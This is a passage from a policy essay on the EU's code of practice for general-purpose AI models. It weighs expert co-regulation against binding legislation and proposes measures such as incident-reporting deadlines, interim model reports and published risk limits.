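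Expert drafting, consultation and official review are probably an adequate substitute for a vote on encryption, testing time or the format of a report, but they are a poor one when the Code decides which risks companies must assess and how much harm the public should accept. Parliament and the Council could have a fixed period to object to the parts of a revised Code that settle those two questions. The 2003 agreement on better law-making envisaged such a right with a two-month limit, which would delay an update only slightly.

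### Would binding rules do better?

If the Commission is powerful enough to make co-regulation work, it may not need co-regulation. Börzel comes close to this conclusion, observing that such arrangements are most likely to emerge in liberal democracies, where they are least necessary. Börzel also finds no theoretical reason or empirical evidence to assume that they work better than government.

Detailed binding rules would have clear advantages. They would apply to Meta and DeepSeek as well as OpenAI, and their drafters could worry less about whether companies would sign. Elected politicians would vote on them. They could also make developers bear costs for the benefit of authors or the public, which is hard to achieve through a negotiated text. Car makers improved their official emissions faster once binding targets were coming, although much of the extra improvement appeared only in laboratory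 tests.

The best reply is that punishing an obvious failure takes less knowledge than writing a good rule. The Commission doesn't need to know the best way to test for a serious risk to prove that a company ignored it. A legislature prescribing the test would need to know this in advance, and it could correct its mistakes only slowly. Companies might also have shared less information with legislators if any disclosure could have become a permanent obligation.

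This reply is convincing for testing methods, but it doesn't justify leaving everything to a code. Some duties require little technical knowledge and are unlikely to become outdated quickly. For example, the Act could set deadlines for reporting incidents and require companies to publish basic facts about each evaluation and submit an interim Model Report before release. Torchio and Goodger want the Code to require the interim report, because regulators who get the report only on release day may learn of a dangerous capability too late.

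A limit on acceptable risk is harder to write into law, because nobody can yet tell reliably whether a model's risk is below it. For now, legislators could require every provider to publish its own limit as a probability of a specified harm. The estimates behind those figures would be rough, but voters and politicians could at least see how much risk each company was accepting on their behalf.
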